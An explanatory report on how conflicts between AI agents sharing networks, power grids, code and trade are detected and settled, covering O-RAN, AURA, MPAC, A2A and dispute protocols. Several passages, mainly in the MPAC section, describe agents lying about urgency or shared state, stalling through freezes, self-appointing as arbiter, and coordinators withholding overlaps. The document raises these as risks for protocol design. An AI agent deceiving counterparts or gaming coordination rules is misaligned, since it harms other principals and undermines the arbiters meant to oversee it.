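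Somebody also needs the power to stop every participant. An American stock exchange has this power because each order must pass through its matching engine, and regulators extend the same price bands to all other venues. Crypto exchanges had no common halt in October 2025, and each protected its own accounts. Agents that act for different companies across the internet also have no common halt. A company can pause its own agent, but if it does so alone, the other side's agent may finish first.

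## AI agents that manage the same telephone network or power grid

A mobile network operator, like a stock exchange, can stop any program that acts on its system. But many programs adjust the same radio cells (the areas that individual antennas serve), and their suppliers may not reveal how the programs make decisions. Operators faced this problem more than a decade ago, when fourth-generation (4G) networks became too dense for engineers to tune by hand.

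*Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers, describes a typical early clash. One program lowers a setting to move phones from a crowded cell to its neighbours. Another, designed to stop phones from switching cells too early, raises the same setting. The later command replaces the earlier one without notice. When the overridden program doesn't detect the intended result, it tries again, and the two can keep undoing each other's changes.

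At first, a single company usually wrote all of a network's control programs and could design them to avoid such clashes. Newer networks can follow O-RAN, a set of specifications from the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, which lets operators combine programs from different suppliers. The survey cites an estimate that more than 50 companies are building these programs. The faster ones, called xApps, respond within 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and the slower ones, called rApps, take more than a second. People can choose the programs and set their priorities, but they can't review each command.

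The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes direct, indirect and implicit conflicts. The clash over the crowded cell is direct, because both programs change the same setting. In an indirect conflict, the programs change different settings that are known to affect the same result. For example, antenna tilt and the crowded-cell setting both shift the boundary where phones switch cells. In an implicit conflict, the settings have no known link. An energy-saving program might switch off part of a cell's capacity, and the program responsible for service quality would detect the slower speeds but not their cause.

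These programs come from different makers but usually serve a single principal, the operator, whereas Qian and colleagues designed MPAC for agents that serve more than one. The operator has the authority to decide conflicts between the programs, but someone still has to notice a conflict and choose a rule for resolving it.

### Five types of conflict

Janz and colleagues classify conflicts more broadly, for AI agents that pursue goals, or "intents", on a network. In a hard contradiction, no plan can satisfy both agents, as when one must keep a cell's data rate below 5 megabits per second and another must keep it above 8. Agents can share a setting without such a conflict. If the second agent only had to keep the rate above 4 megabits per second, any rate between 4 and 5 would satisfy both.

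Soft contradictions, which the draft calls the most common type, arise when meeting one goal makes another harder to meet, but both may still be achievable. For example, one agent has to provide a minimum bandwidth and another has to keep costs under a limit. More bandwidth usually costs more, but often nobody knows whether both targets can be met until the system tries.

In an action and ordering conflict, the result depends on which agent acts first. Suppose one agent is moving traffic off a link that another is about to shut down for repairs. Calls drop only if the link shuts down before the traffic has moved.

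An impact-level conflict is harder to spot because the agents act on different things. One agent might tilt an antenna to improve coverage, while a power-saving function elsewhere cancels the improvement. Finally, an agent's goal may conflict with something no agent chose, such as a limit an engineer set by hand. The agent then has no other agent to negotiate with, so either a precedence rule must settle the conflict or someone has to restate the limit as a goal the system can weigh against others.

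Janz and colleagues argue that the choice of remedy depends more on when a conflict becomes visible than on its type. Software can detect some conflicts by comparing the agents' goals and plans before they act. Others emerge only when the network tries to meet all the goals together. *Inter-Agent Conflict and Coordination* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides about the draft, places hard contradictions, ordering conflicts and collisions with fixed rules mostly in the first group. Soft and impact-level conflicts mostly emerge in operation. Git's conflict check similarly misses conflicts that appear only when the merged code runs.

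The draft states that emergent conflicts dominate live operation but gives no counts. The survey does support the view that they are the harder problem. Wadud and colleagues found no study that detected an implicit conflict on real control equipment, traced its cause, corrected it and checked that the network recovered. One difficulty is that a change in traffic or radio conditions can look just like interference from another program. Testing each program alone before deployment helps, but *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) points out that the harm from the same pair of programs can vary greatly with operating conditions. A pair that works well at night may clash during the evening peak.

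### Ways to divide a cell's capacity

The draft lists ten kinds of mechanism for resolving conflicts. An invented example shows how the main ones differ. A cell has 50 units of capacity, and two agents each request 30, one for a hospital's video link and the other for a stadium's phones.

A fixed priority gives the hospital 30 units and the stadium the remaining 20. This method is fast, easy to audit, and suited to conflicts that software can detect in advance. It becomes unwieldy when many agents have different preferences, and it doesn't account for how much each side would lose by giving way.

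Combined utility scores take those losses into account. Each agent's result receives a score *u*, and a program chooses the division with the highest weighted total:

total = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂

Suppose the hospital scores 1.00 with 30 units and 0.95 with 24, while the stadium scores 0.60 with 20 units and 0.90 with 26. With equal weights, the 24–26 split has the higher total, 1.85 to 1.60. If the hospital counts ten times as much, the 30–20 split has the higher total, 10.6 to 10.4. Someone has to choose the weights and put video quality and stadium coverage on the same scale.

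In a market, the agents bid for capacity, so the stadium could buy six units from the hospital if it valued them more. Markets suit disputes over resources between agents that keep their valuations private, but not disputes over aims, such as whether a cell should be on at all. Janz and colleagues cite theoretical work by Lovén and others, which found that if services depend on one another in a tree-like pattern, a market can match the result of a fully informed planner, and no agent gains by lying about its valuation. When the dependencies are more complex, prices may never settle.

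Agents can negotiate without a common currency. The hospital's agent could give up six units now in return for priority later, without revealing how much it needs them. Bargaining theory has formulas for dividing the gains from such a deal, but the agents may still fail to agree.

Constraint optimisation treats the dispute as a search for the combination of settings with the lowest total penalty. Each combination gets a penalty for every requirement it breaks, with a very large one for allocating more than 50 units and a smaller one for each unit that an agent goes short. A program can search across many cells at once, provided that engineers know which agents are involved and can express the agents' needs as constraints.

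Rehearsal tests a proposed division on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, before the real network changes. It is the natural remedy for emergent conflicts and can be combined with any of the other methods. However, it takes time, and an inaccurate simulation could let a harmful change through.

Several of these methods rely on agents to report their needs honestly. According to Wadud and colleagues, false reports by one program cut overall performance by up to 10% in a simulated five-cell network. None of the studies they surveyed used a payment scheme or other mechanism that would make honesty the best strategy. The favourable market result covers only a single round of trading. Janz and colleagues cite a later paper which found that monitoring doesn't deter cheating by agents that persist and learn, and that structural changes, such as binding commitments and competition among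 providers, are necessary.

Some methods are also too slow. In one system the survey describes, a language model took about 9 seconds to turn a request into a network policy, while the two control steps that followed took 2.4 and 0.7 milliseconds. Language models could therefore negotiate policies for the slower programs but could not resolve conflicts between the fast ones. Another system, which recorded rApp decisions on a shared ledger for later audit, took an average of 15.4 seconds per decision.

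The survey doesn't find that learned coordination is generally better than fixed rules. Researchers have tested simple methods, such as intercepting commands and applying priorities, on physical equipment, but they have tested many of the more complex ones only on synthetic data. The studies also don't share a benchmark, so their reported gains are hard to compare.

### Limits, decision, rehearsal and rollback

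Janz and colleagues recommend combining methods in a fixed order. First, limits rule out unsafe or unauthorised actions. A decision method suited to the type of conflict then chooses among the remaining actions, and the system tests the choice on a digital twin. If the action still causes problems on the real network, the system returns to the last configuration known to work and alerts an operator.

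They illustrate this with an operator increasing the capacity of a network slice, a share of the network reserved for one kind of service. This slice must respond very quickly. Four automatic functions take part, and each works correctly by itself. The first manages the capacity increase. A radio function reassigns capacity within a fraction of a second, taking some from a neighbouring "donor" slice. A transport function recalculates routes and queues, which takes seconds to minutes. An admission function starts accepting new connections as soon as the larger quota appears.

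The trouble arises because the three responses take effect at different speeds. The donor slice has already lost radio capacity and the new connections are arriving, but the transport network has not finished adjusting. For a while the donor slice responds too slowly, and users at the edge of its coverage get too little data. Checking each request separately would reveal no error, because each response is correct and the problem is in their timing.

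Under the recommended sequence, the operator first sets delay and capacity limits for each slice. A utility calculation, weighted by each slice's revenue and the penalties for poor service, then produces a single plan for the capacity increase and the new connections. The digital twin tests candidate plans and rejects dangerous ones. If a bad plan gets through, the network returns to its earlier configuration.

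This is a thought experiment, and the twin would have to reproduce the timing of all the functions to catch the problem. The admission function could instead wait until the transport function had finished, which is simpler and might also work. That would delay the extra capacity by seconds or minutes, but it would hold back the risky action without requiring anyone to predict its full effect.

### What the standards leave open

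The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has specified parts of this sequence. Its 2021 rules for automatic control loops let an operator prioritize loops, disable particular actions and put simultaneous actions in order. They also provide for assessing the effects afterwards. A 2024 specification adds weighted utility scores and trial runs on a digital twin, and a January 2026 report covers pricing and negotiation between customers that share a network.

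An early conflict manager from the O-RAN Software Community, which develops open-source software for O-RAN networks, let an xApp request guidance before acting but supported only direct conflicts. Under a newer specification published by ETSI, the control platform can request xApps' help in detecting, avoiding or resolving a conflict. It defines who sends each request and response but leaves the choice of help to the platform's developer. Wadud and colleagues report that O-RAN's October 2026 release also covers conflicts over configurations and policies but does not set a single objective for resolving them.

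The biggest gap is between separate controllers. O-RAN has no specification for resolving conflicts between them, according to the survey, so operators that share radio spectrum have to rely on management links or separate agreements. In these cases, there may be no single authority to make network conflicts manageable.

*AI based Network Management Agent(NMA)* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves a similar gap. It proposes AI agents that interpret goals, plan changes and carry them out through existing network controllers, and it includes an interface through which these agents can communicate. Janz and colleagues reviewed the February version and found that it discussed conflicts between an agent and a controller, but that conflict between two agents was "essentially absent".

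The July version, published after that criticism, lists negotiation and commitment among the possible uses of the interface but doesn't define a protocol for them. Zhao and colleagues explicitly leave detailed protocols to other documents, so the omission is partly a choice of scope. The only conflicts the July version names are still between agents and controllers. It requires human confirmation of risky changes, a handover to people when results are abnormal, and rollback. But if two agents' users had confirmed opposite changes, their confirmations would not settle the dispute.

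Janz and colleagues recommend placing each agent inside a management domain, a part of the network with one authority and existing conflict rules. Agents would then need a separate conflict procedure mainly when they belonged to different domains. For those cases, the interface should let agents exchange plans before acting and report back any conflicts found later. This advice favours ETSI's approach, which Janz and colleagues helped to develop, but it would also avoid creating a second set of rules for the same equipment.

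Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, working papers that individuals can submit to the IETF without its endorsement, and neither is a standard. An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless its authors replace it, so the June draft by Janz and colleagues is due to expire on 12 December 2026.

### AURA: two agents in one cell

In September 2026, Natanzi and Tang tested a small arbiter called AURA on working 5G software with a simulated radio link (*Taming the Agentic RAN*). The test used one cell with 51 units of capacity, called resource blocks, and two slices. The first had a maximum delay of 18 milliseconds and the second a minimum data rate of 8 megabits per second.

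Two agents acted every five seconds under simple fixed rules, and neither had any information about the other. The service agent raised a slice's quota by two blocks whenever the slice missed its target. The energy agent controlled a cap on the cell's total capacity, lowering it by two blocks when the cell used less than 72% of the cap and raising it when use exceeded 92%. The slices' quotas started at 22 and 18 blocks, and the cap started at 48.

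Their aims conflict. The service agent reserves extra capacity to reduce delay, the energy agent treats the spare capacity as waste and lowers the cap, and the delay rises again. Each agent also sees the effect of an action only after about seven seconds, so it may act again before it knows whether the first action was enough.

AURA allowed an action only if it passed three checks: the quotas fit under the cap and left the first slice at least a minimum quota, the setting had not changed in the previous eight seconds, and the change was at least one block. If proposals conflicted, actions to restore the first slice's service had the highest priority and energy saving had the lowest. The arbiter gave agents the reason for each rejection and did not need information about how they made decisions.

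Natanzi and Tang compared four arrangements, testing each in five six-minute runs. Every run included two periods of heavier traffic. The table shows averages. The figures for movements of the quota and cap exclude the first 40 seconds, when the system was settling.

| Result | No agents | Service agent only | Both agents | Both with AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of first slice's quota, in blocks | 0 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
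| Movement of cap, in blocks | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Movement of cap in second traffic cycle, in blocks | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| First slice over its delay limit | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Second slice below its minimum data rate | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |

AURA steadied the cell and protected the second slice. Over its five runs it rejected 548 proposals, 537 because the quotas would have exceeded the cap and 11 because the setting had changed too recently. Each run had about 110 rejections, with roughly 72 turns per agent. The runs settled close to quotas of 26 and 18 and a cap of 44. At those values the agents were in a stalemate, because the service agent could not add two blocks and the energy agent could not remove two.

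The experiment is less convincing as evidence that the conflict itself caused the instability, because Natanzi and Tang didn't run the energy agent alone. Only that agent can change the cap, so the cap was bound to stay still when the service agent ran alone. The results therefore can't show how much of the cap's movement came from the interaction. In the second traffic cycle, the cap moved by at most one step in four of the five runs with both agents.

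The second slice also fared worse with the service agent alone than with both agents. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping one agent within the capacity the cell allowed. This supports the advice to set limits first, since a limit helps even without a second agent.

Natanzi and Tang also argue that the changes must eventually stop if the number of possible settings is finite and each approved change improves the most important unmet aim without harming a more important one. Their argument relies on the eight-second wait being longer than the seven-second delay, so that an agent sees the effect of one approved change before the arbiter allows another to the same setting. The resulting division of capacity would be workable, but not necessarily the best one. The published proof is only a sketch, and AURA's three checks don't measure whether a change improves an aim.

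The slice that was supposed to have priority did worse with AURA, exceeding its delay limit 92.9% of the time, compared with 82.8% when no agents ran. The simulated radio was so noisy that every arrangement missed the limit most of the time, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to a real network. When the researchers fixed the quotas and cap at AURA's usual final values and removed the agents, the figure was 87.0%. They could not fully explain the remaining difference.

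The AURA paper suggests letting an agent propose two changes together. The service agent could then ask for a larger quota and a higher cap as one action, which would avoid the stalemate. Further tests of AURA are planned with more cells, real radio links and agents based on language models. The arbiter might treat those agents the same way, but it relies on each agent to declare the effect of its action correctly.

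### Cost against reserves on a power grid

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, published in April 2026 by researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describes a simulated local power grid with two diesel generators, two batteries and three solar installations. The study used two language-model agents, both running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A cost agent tried to supply electricity cheaply, and a resilience agent tried to save fuel and keep the batteries charged for emergencies. Each could use software to calculate its ideal settings and how much a compromise would set back its objective, without revealing that objective to the other.

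The researchers chose an evening hour in which the agents disagreed about all the generators and batteries. The cost agent's plan drew 0.6 megawatts from the diesel generators and about 0.34 from the batteries. The resilience agent's plan kept the generators off and charged the batteries at about 0.34 megawatts. Over 20 trials, the study compared three ways to settle the disagreement: direct negotiation, mediation by another AI agent, and a fixed mathematical procedure.

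The fixed procedure computes a weighted average of the two proposals, shows it to the agents and asks them to revise. After the first round, each agent's weight is

*w* = distance from its first proposal to the last average ÷ distance from its current proposal to the last average

Suppose the agents only have to decide how fast to charge or discharge one battery. The cost agent proposes discharging it at 300 kilowatts and the resilience agent proposes charging it at 300, so the first average is zero. The cost agent then moves to 150, while the resilience agent doesn't change its proposal. A plain average would now be 75 kilowatts of charging, which would reward the resilience agent for not moving. The formula gives the cost agent a weight of 2 and the resilience agent a weight of 1, which keeps the average at zero, so the cost agent is no longer penalized for compromising first.

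In one randomly chosen trial of each method, direct negotiation took 5 rounds to reach agreement and mediation took 9. The fixed procedure reached the 10-round limit without agreement because the resilience agent would not switch from charging the batteries to discharging them. That agent became less flexible as the rounds went on. When the agents don't agree by the limit, the procedure imposes its last average, so the grid still gets an instruction.

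The study scored each result from 0, the worst for an agent, to 1, the best. These are the averages:

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| AI mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods produced better results for both agents than splitting the difference, which was possible because the agents had different priorities. The cost agent valued the batteries more than the diesel generators, so it could trade diesel power for some battery power.

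Direct negotiation reached efficient results, in which neither agent could do better without making the other worse off, but the results varied more from trial to trial and often favoured one agent. The researchers conclude that more structure made results more consistent and fairer but less efficient. The average scores don't show the gain in fairness. The gap between the agents' averages was 0.07 for both direct negotiation and the fixed procedure, and 0.12 for the mediator. However, the researchers judged fairness by how evenly the agents shared the losses in each trial, and unequal results in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

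The 20 trials repeated the same hour and synthetic data, so they measure how much the agents' behaviour varies, not how well the methods cope with different grid conditions. Both agents used the same model, and the study didn't test whether an agent could gain by pretending to be flexible.

As in the telephone network, one operator controls the equipment, and every instruction passes through the conflict procedure before it reaches a generator or battery. The operator could let the agents negotiate while there is time and use the fixed procedure if they fail to agree. Decisions made an hour ahead would leave time for a person to approve an unusual compromise, although the study didn't include this step.

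## MPAC, a proposed protocol for agents with different owners

Qian and colleagues designed the Multi-Principal Agent Coordination Protocol (MPAC), published in April 2026, for agents whose owners have no authority over each other. Alice and Bob, the engineers whose coding agents edit the same login code, are in this position, whereas a telephone or power company can impose one conflict procedure on every agent that manages its equipment. Under MPAC, agents announce what they plan to change. A coordinator looks for overlaps, orders the changes, and locks the disputed files or other resources if nobody resolves the conflict in time.

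### What MCP and A2A leave open

MCP connects agents to tools such as databases. In its July 2026 version, a tool can interrupt a request to ask the user for a missing detail or a confirmation, for example before it deletes data (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This protects users from mistakes by their own agents. But as Qian and colleagues point out, MCP has no rule for two agents that call the same tool at the same time. A tool's developer can add one, but agents may then face a different rule in every tool.

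A2A connects agents to one another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects. An agent card describes an agent and how to reach it, a task is a unit of work, a message carries text or data, and an artifact is the result. The agent that does the work keeps its model, memory and plans private. The client, the agent or program that requested the work, sees only the task's status, such as in progress, finished or rejected.

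Qian and colleagues argue that A2A is also "single-principal by design", with one agent in charge that hands out tasks and settles any doubts. The current *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* doesn't support this claim. It describes independent agents that work together "as peers". Each agent can refuse a task and sets its own access rules, which can follow the boundaries between organisations.

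Companies also use A2A across those boundaries. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Tencent is connecting its messaging app WeChat to the phone assistants of Huawei and other manufacturers, so that an assistant can start a call or send a message. Microsoft (2026) tells developers they can open an internal agent to outside partners without rewriting it.

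Qian and colleagues make a stronger case that A2A can't settle a conflict between two principals. Its operations let a client send messages, follow or cancel a task, and read an agent's card. None of them lets two clients declare competing plans for the same file or find out which of them should yield.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents each use A2A to ask a third agent, which manages the code, to change the login file. The third agent may accept both tasks. A2A protects privacy by requiring the third agent to show each client only the tasks that client has permission to see, so Alice's agent may never learn of Bob's conflicting request.

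Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, doesn't close this gap. It added multi-tenancy, but A2A Protocol's *Multi-Tenancy and Multi-Agent Routing* uses the term for directing requests to several agents behind one address. It also lets an agent pause a task when it needs more authority and ask its client for approval. If the client is working for another agent, it can pass the request to that agent, and so on until the request reaches a person. In the login example, one chain of requests would end with Alice and the other with Bob, and both might approve.

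*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, notes that A2A doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. An A2A task also has no field that names the operation the client wants. The receiving agent has to infer the operation from ordinary text, which makes it hard for software to check whether two tasks overlap.

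### The login code under MPAC

Qian and colleagues tested MPAC on the login example with two Claude agents and a web application of five files, each with deliberate faults. The security bug was in how the application checks whether a login has expired, and Alice's agent had to edit two files to fix it. Bob's agent planned to reorganise the same two files and a third. Both agents announced their plans before editing. The coordinator found the files that appeared in both plans and sent a conflict report that rated the overlap as medium severity.

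The researchers then asked each agent separately how to handle the conflict, without giving either side priority. Alice's agent wanted to go first because the bug was a critical security flaw. Bob's agent agreed that the repair was urgent and offered to wait. Once the conflict was resolved, Alice's agent committed its change, which in MPAC means telling the coordinator that the change is done.

Bob's agent then submitted a change based on the old files, and the coordinator rejected it. Every change in MPAC includes fingerprints of the affected files from before and after the edit. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if any part of a file changes. Suppose the original login file has the fingerprint 7a, and Alice's repair changes it to c3. If Bob's agent then submits a change based on 7a, that change is out of date because the coordinator's record now shows c3. Bob's agent fetched the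 repaired files, redid its work using them and submitted it again.

The fingerprint check would have protected Alice's repair even if neither agent had announced a plan. Announcements are meant to save work by revealing overlaps early, but in this run Bob's agent still had to redo its change.

The coordinator also finds only the overlaps that appear in the agents' lists. If one agent changed a function while another added a call to it in a different file, the coordinator would miss the clash, as Git would, because the lists would not overlap and every fingerprint would match. In *AI agent collisions*, the software developer Hall (2026) argues that agents should list the interfaces and shared resources they expect to change, as well as the files, and check the list again as the work grows. MPAC lets agents update their plans and lets developers extend the format for describing them, but Qian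 and colleagues have not yet tested richer descriptions.

Bob's agent gave way at once, so the run shows little about how MPAC handles a persistent dispute. In another test, two agents refused to yield, and one escalated the conflict to a third Claude agent, which had instructions to act as a judge and made a binding decision.

A third test used MPAC to plan a family holiday, with days and budget categories in place of files. The father's agent proposed camping on the second and third days, and the mother's agent proposed a small hotel on the second. They settled on the hotel for the second day and camping for the third. The coordinator then accepted the itinerary as a single change, so that no part of it could take effect without the rest.

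### Five layers and a logical clock

MPAC divides its 21 types of message mainly among five layers:

| Layer | Purpose | In the login example |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Register agents and give them roles | Both agents join |
| Intent | Announce plans | Each agent lists the files it will change |
| Operation | Propose and record changes | The coordinator accepts Alice's change and rejects Bob's outdated one |
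| Conflict | Report overlaps and collect positions | The agents agree that Alice's goes first |
| Governance | Control who may decide a conflict | No arbiter has to step in |

Announced plans expire, so an agent can't reserve a file forever by announcing one and disappearing. If an agent stops responding, another can ask for approval to take over its plan.

To decide which message came first, MPAC uses a logical clock, a counter that orders events without relying on the time of day. This avoids errors from computer clocks that disagree slightly. Under the usual rule, each participant adds one to its counter for every event and attaches the result to its messages. When a message arrives, the recipient sets its own counter to

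new value = max(own value, received value) + 1

Suppose Alice's agent sends a change numbered 7 while the counter of Bob's agent stands at 4. When the message arrives, Bob's counter jumps to 8, so his next message is number 9. An event that could have influenced another therefore has the lower number. But a lower number doesn't mean that an event could have influenced a later-numbered one, because an agent may send message 9 without having received message 7.

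The coordinator's own counter sets the official order. The coordinator also adds a second number that rises each time it restarts, to distinguish messages sent before a crash from those sent after it. When no conflict is open, the earlier change stands and the later one has to adapt to it, much like time priority on a stock exchange.

### Approval before or after a change

Each MPAC session either requires agents to get approval before they act or lets them act without it, and can't mix the two. Where approval is required, an agent proposes a change, waits for the coordinator's permission, makes the change and then reports it. Qian and colleagues recommend this for agents from different organisations. Without approval, agents make changes and then report them. This is faster and may suit a team whose members trust each other, but someone may have to undo a change that turns out to conflict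 with another. Rules for such rollbacks are planned for MPAC's next version.

The coordinator also checks who may settle a conflict. Before a conflict is escalated, only an owner or arbiter may settle it. After that, only the participant who received the escalated conflict or an arbiter may do so. Participants can't promote themselves, because the coordinator grants only the roles that the session's policy allows. An agent that claims to be an arbiter without permission becomes an ordinary contributor.

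MPAC can enforce the policy, but the principals have to agree on it in advance. Alice and Bob would need to choose an arbiter they both accept, and if both have the role of owner, they would also need a rule to stop either from deciding in their own favour.

### When nobody decides in time

If a conflict remains unresolved when the session's time limit expires, the coordinator freezes the resources on which the two plans overlap. It rejects any change that touches them. It also rejects new plans that involve only frozen resources, but accepts with a warning those that also involve other resources. A decision on the conflict lifts the freeze.

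A freeze prevents one agent from winning by acting while the other waits for a ruling. But in sessions that don't require prior approval, an agent that can edit the files directly could change a frozen file and then report the change, and the coordinator could only reject the report.

Freezes cause problems when the arbiter is slow to respond. Suppose the time limit is ten minutes and the engineer who acts as arbiter is asleep for eight hours. The login code stays locked for almost the whole night with the security bug still in it. Agents that have no part in the dispute also have to wait if they need those files.

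A freeze also favours whoever prefers things as they are. Bob loses little if his tidying waits until morning, while Alice's users remain exposed to the bug. A company that wanted to delay a competitor could announce a plan that overlaps with the competitor's, dispute every proposed solution and let the time run out. A plan that covered the whole repository would let it delay every other participant. None of these steps requires a forged message or breaks a rule about who may decide.

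MPAC has a three-phase procedure that can eventually force such a conflict to close, but the company may want only a few hours' delay. Stock exchanges partly avoid this problem because their trading pauses usually end after a few minutes, whether or not anyone has made a decision. MPAC sessions could likewise set a default for when time runs out, such as letting security repairs go first. This would give agents less reason to stall, but more reason to describe their changes as security repairs.

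### A benchmark based on one run

Qian and colleagues also measured whether MPAC saves time. Three agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, reviewed a pull request that affected three connected parts of a program. In the baseline, which the paper describes as human-mediated, they worked one after another and dealt with conflicts once the work was done. With MPAC they announced their plans and worked at the same time. The researchers ran each version once:

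| Time, in seconds | Baseline | MPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Start to finish | 131.76 | 27.38 |
| Agents deciding, added together | 63.11 | 57.13 |
| Waiting, exchanging messages and redoing work, added together | 68.65 | 3.02 |

The whole review was 4.8 times as fast with MPAC. The agents spent nearly as long on their own decisions as before, so the speedup didn't come from cutting the reviews short.

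But much of the speedup came from letting the agents work simultaneously, which doesn't require MPAC. With MPAC, the agents' deciding and waiting times add up to 60.15 seconds, so the review would have taken about that long if they had taken turns. That would have been 2.2 times as fast as the baseline, and working in parallel made it another 2.2 times as fast. Even the first gain may have come partly from parallel work, since part of the baseline's waiting was agents waiting for their turn.

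A better comparison would have three agents work in parallel without MPAC and repair collisions afterwards. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a single run proves little about other cases, and they plan to vary the number of agents, the difficulty of the task and the frequency of conflicts. The benchmark measured only time, so it doesn't show whether the reviews were good.

### Hostile agents, large groups and a partisan coordinator

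MPAC's software passed 66 tests in which the researchers tried to get around its rules. In these tests, agents sent messages without joining the session, appointed themselves arbiter, or left out an optional label to try to avoid a freeze.

Those tests cover agents that break the rules, but an agent can also lie in a message that follows them. Bob's agent accepted that Alice's repair was urgent, and a competitor's agent would have a reason to call every change urgent. Qian and colleagues say they have yet to thoroughly analyse participants that lie about the shared state or try to evade authority. They also list checking signatures and establishing trust between organisations as unfinished work.

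Most tests with live agents involved two or three at a time. Every participant currently receives every message, so if 100 agents each announced one plan, the coordinator would deliver 9,900 copies before anyone raised a conflict. The next version is supposed to let agents subscribe only to messages about the resources they use. That would reduce the traffic, but a human arbiter could still face more disputes than one person can decide.

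The coordinator has a lot of power because it sets the order of messages, looks for overlaps, assigns roles and checks who may decide. In one of the demonstrations, two people on different machines worked through a coordinator that ran on one person's side. That is fine for colleagues, but a competitor running the coordinator could delay the other side's messages or fail to report an overlap. MPAC assumes that a coordinator may crash but will otherwise follow the protocol.

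If the coordinator crashes, agents must stop changing anything shared until it returns. After restarting, the coordinator rebuilds its record and looks for participants whose version of the shared state no longer matches. Someone with authority has to settle any differences, because merging them automatically could hide who changed what.

A neutral host would be easier for both sides to trust. The company that hosts a code repository already controls which changes enter it, much as an exchange controls its order book. It could run the coordinator for Alice and Bob even if they worked for competing firms, as long as both accepted its policy. Coordinating agents that share several services would be harder, because no single host would control everything they can change.

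### Other proposals and standards work in 2026

Qian and colleagues have released Python and TypeScript versions of MPAC, which exchanged 14 messages without any mismatch in format. They want outside developers to look for faults in the design, and aren't asking anyone to use it in production yet. MCP is far more established, and its main software libraries get nearly half a billion downloads a month.

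AWS, Amazon's cloud business, already publishes guidance for agents with a single owner. Its *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems* recommends an arbiter agent that acts only when another agent asks it to resolve a conflict. The arbiter follows stored policies, such as an order of priority for a scarce resource or instructions for rolling back a forbidden change, and asks a person to handle anything it can't resolve. This is simpler than MPAC because the owner can choose the arbiter and change its policies at will. Two companies could use the same design only if they first agreed on who controls the arbiter.

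General standards work has focused on connecting agents and identifying them. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which also hosts MCP. The foundation lists projects for giving agents instructions, running them, connecting them to tools, managing their traffic and letting them communicate. It does not mention settling conflicts between owners in any of its project descriptions.

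Work on agent identity could still supply part of what a conflict protocol needs. A draft standard at the IETF would let a program identify itself with a web address where others can find the keys to check its messages. The identity would depend on a web domain that a known organisation controls, which would help Alice's agent find out who is responsible for the other edits. AGNTCY's tools add a signed badge that shows who published an agent, but the project notes that a valid badge doesn't establish whether the publisher can be trusted.

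*Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026), an individual submission to the IETF, proposes that organisations explicitly authorise dealings between their agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a series NIST has begun on agents' identity and permissions. Permission alone would not have prevented the clash over the login code, because both agents were allowed to edit it.

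A2A may offer the easiest route to wider use, because developers can add functions to it through extensions. AGNTCY has sketched an extension in which a client states the action it wants and the resource it will affect. It is meant to control permissions, but a coordinator could use the same statement to look for overlaps. As of August 2026, nobody had registered such an extension.

An extension for conflicts would also have to be compulsory to be of much use. Under A2A's rules, an agent that doesn't support an optional extension should ignore it and carry on, so an agent could escape the conflict rules by not supporting them. If the extension were compulsory, a shared service would have to turn away every client that lacked it, which would be impractical for most services until most agents had adopted it.

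## Proposed dispute procedures for trade between AI agents

A conflict between trading AI agents may appear only after payment, too late for the kind of advance warning MPAC provides. Suppose a company's agent pays $400 for a dataset of 50,000 customer reviews to train a program that sorts complaints. The selling agent delivers the file within seconds. An hour later, the buying agent finds that a third of the reviews are duplicates and asks for a refund. The selling agent replies with a signed delivery log and a fingerprint of the file, which prove that the file arrived intact.

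The log proves what the seller sent but not that it matched the buyer's order, so both agents can be right. If the contract promised 50,000 different reviews, a program can settle the dispute by counting them, but if it promised only data "suitable for training", someone has to decide what that means.

Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, proposes the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol for trade between American businesses. Software decides questions such as whether a signature is valid or an agent exceeded its limits. Complaints about quality or unclear terms go to arbitrators, private judges whose decisions both sides agree in advance to accept. Stone reports that about 40% of cases at Kleros, a blockchain-based jury service, concern unclear terms rather than what happened. The paper cites only Kleros's home page, so the figure is hard to check.

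### Filing, evidence and award under ADP

Kotecha (2025), in *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, had already proposed a more general procedure, ADP. The buying agent files a claim with a dispute service. The claim names both agents, the organisations behind them, the contract, the amount and the earlier agreement to settle disputes this way. The service checks the claim's signature and notifies the seller, whose agent can admit or deny each part of the claim or make a counterclaim. If the seller misses the deadline, the service may rule for the buyer by default.

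Both sides then submit evidence, each item with a signature, a timestamp and a digital fingerprint. The service logs every step, and each log entry contains the previous entry's fingerprint, so nobody can alter an old entry without causing a mismatch. A panel of people, AI systems or both decides the case and issues its ruling in two versions, one for software and one for people. The parties can instead agree on non-binding mediation, or on a technical expert who applies a formula from the contract.

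In Kotecha's example, one company claims $5,000 from another because responses took longer than 200 milliseconds. Two AI judges and one human uphold the claim and give the loser 30 days to pay.

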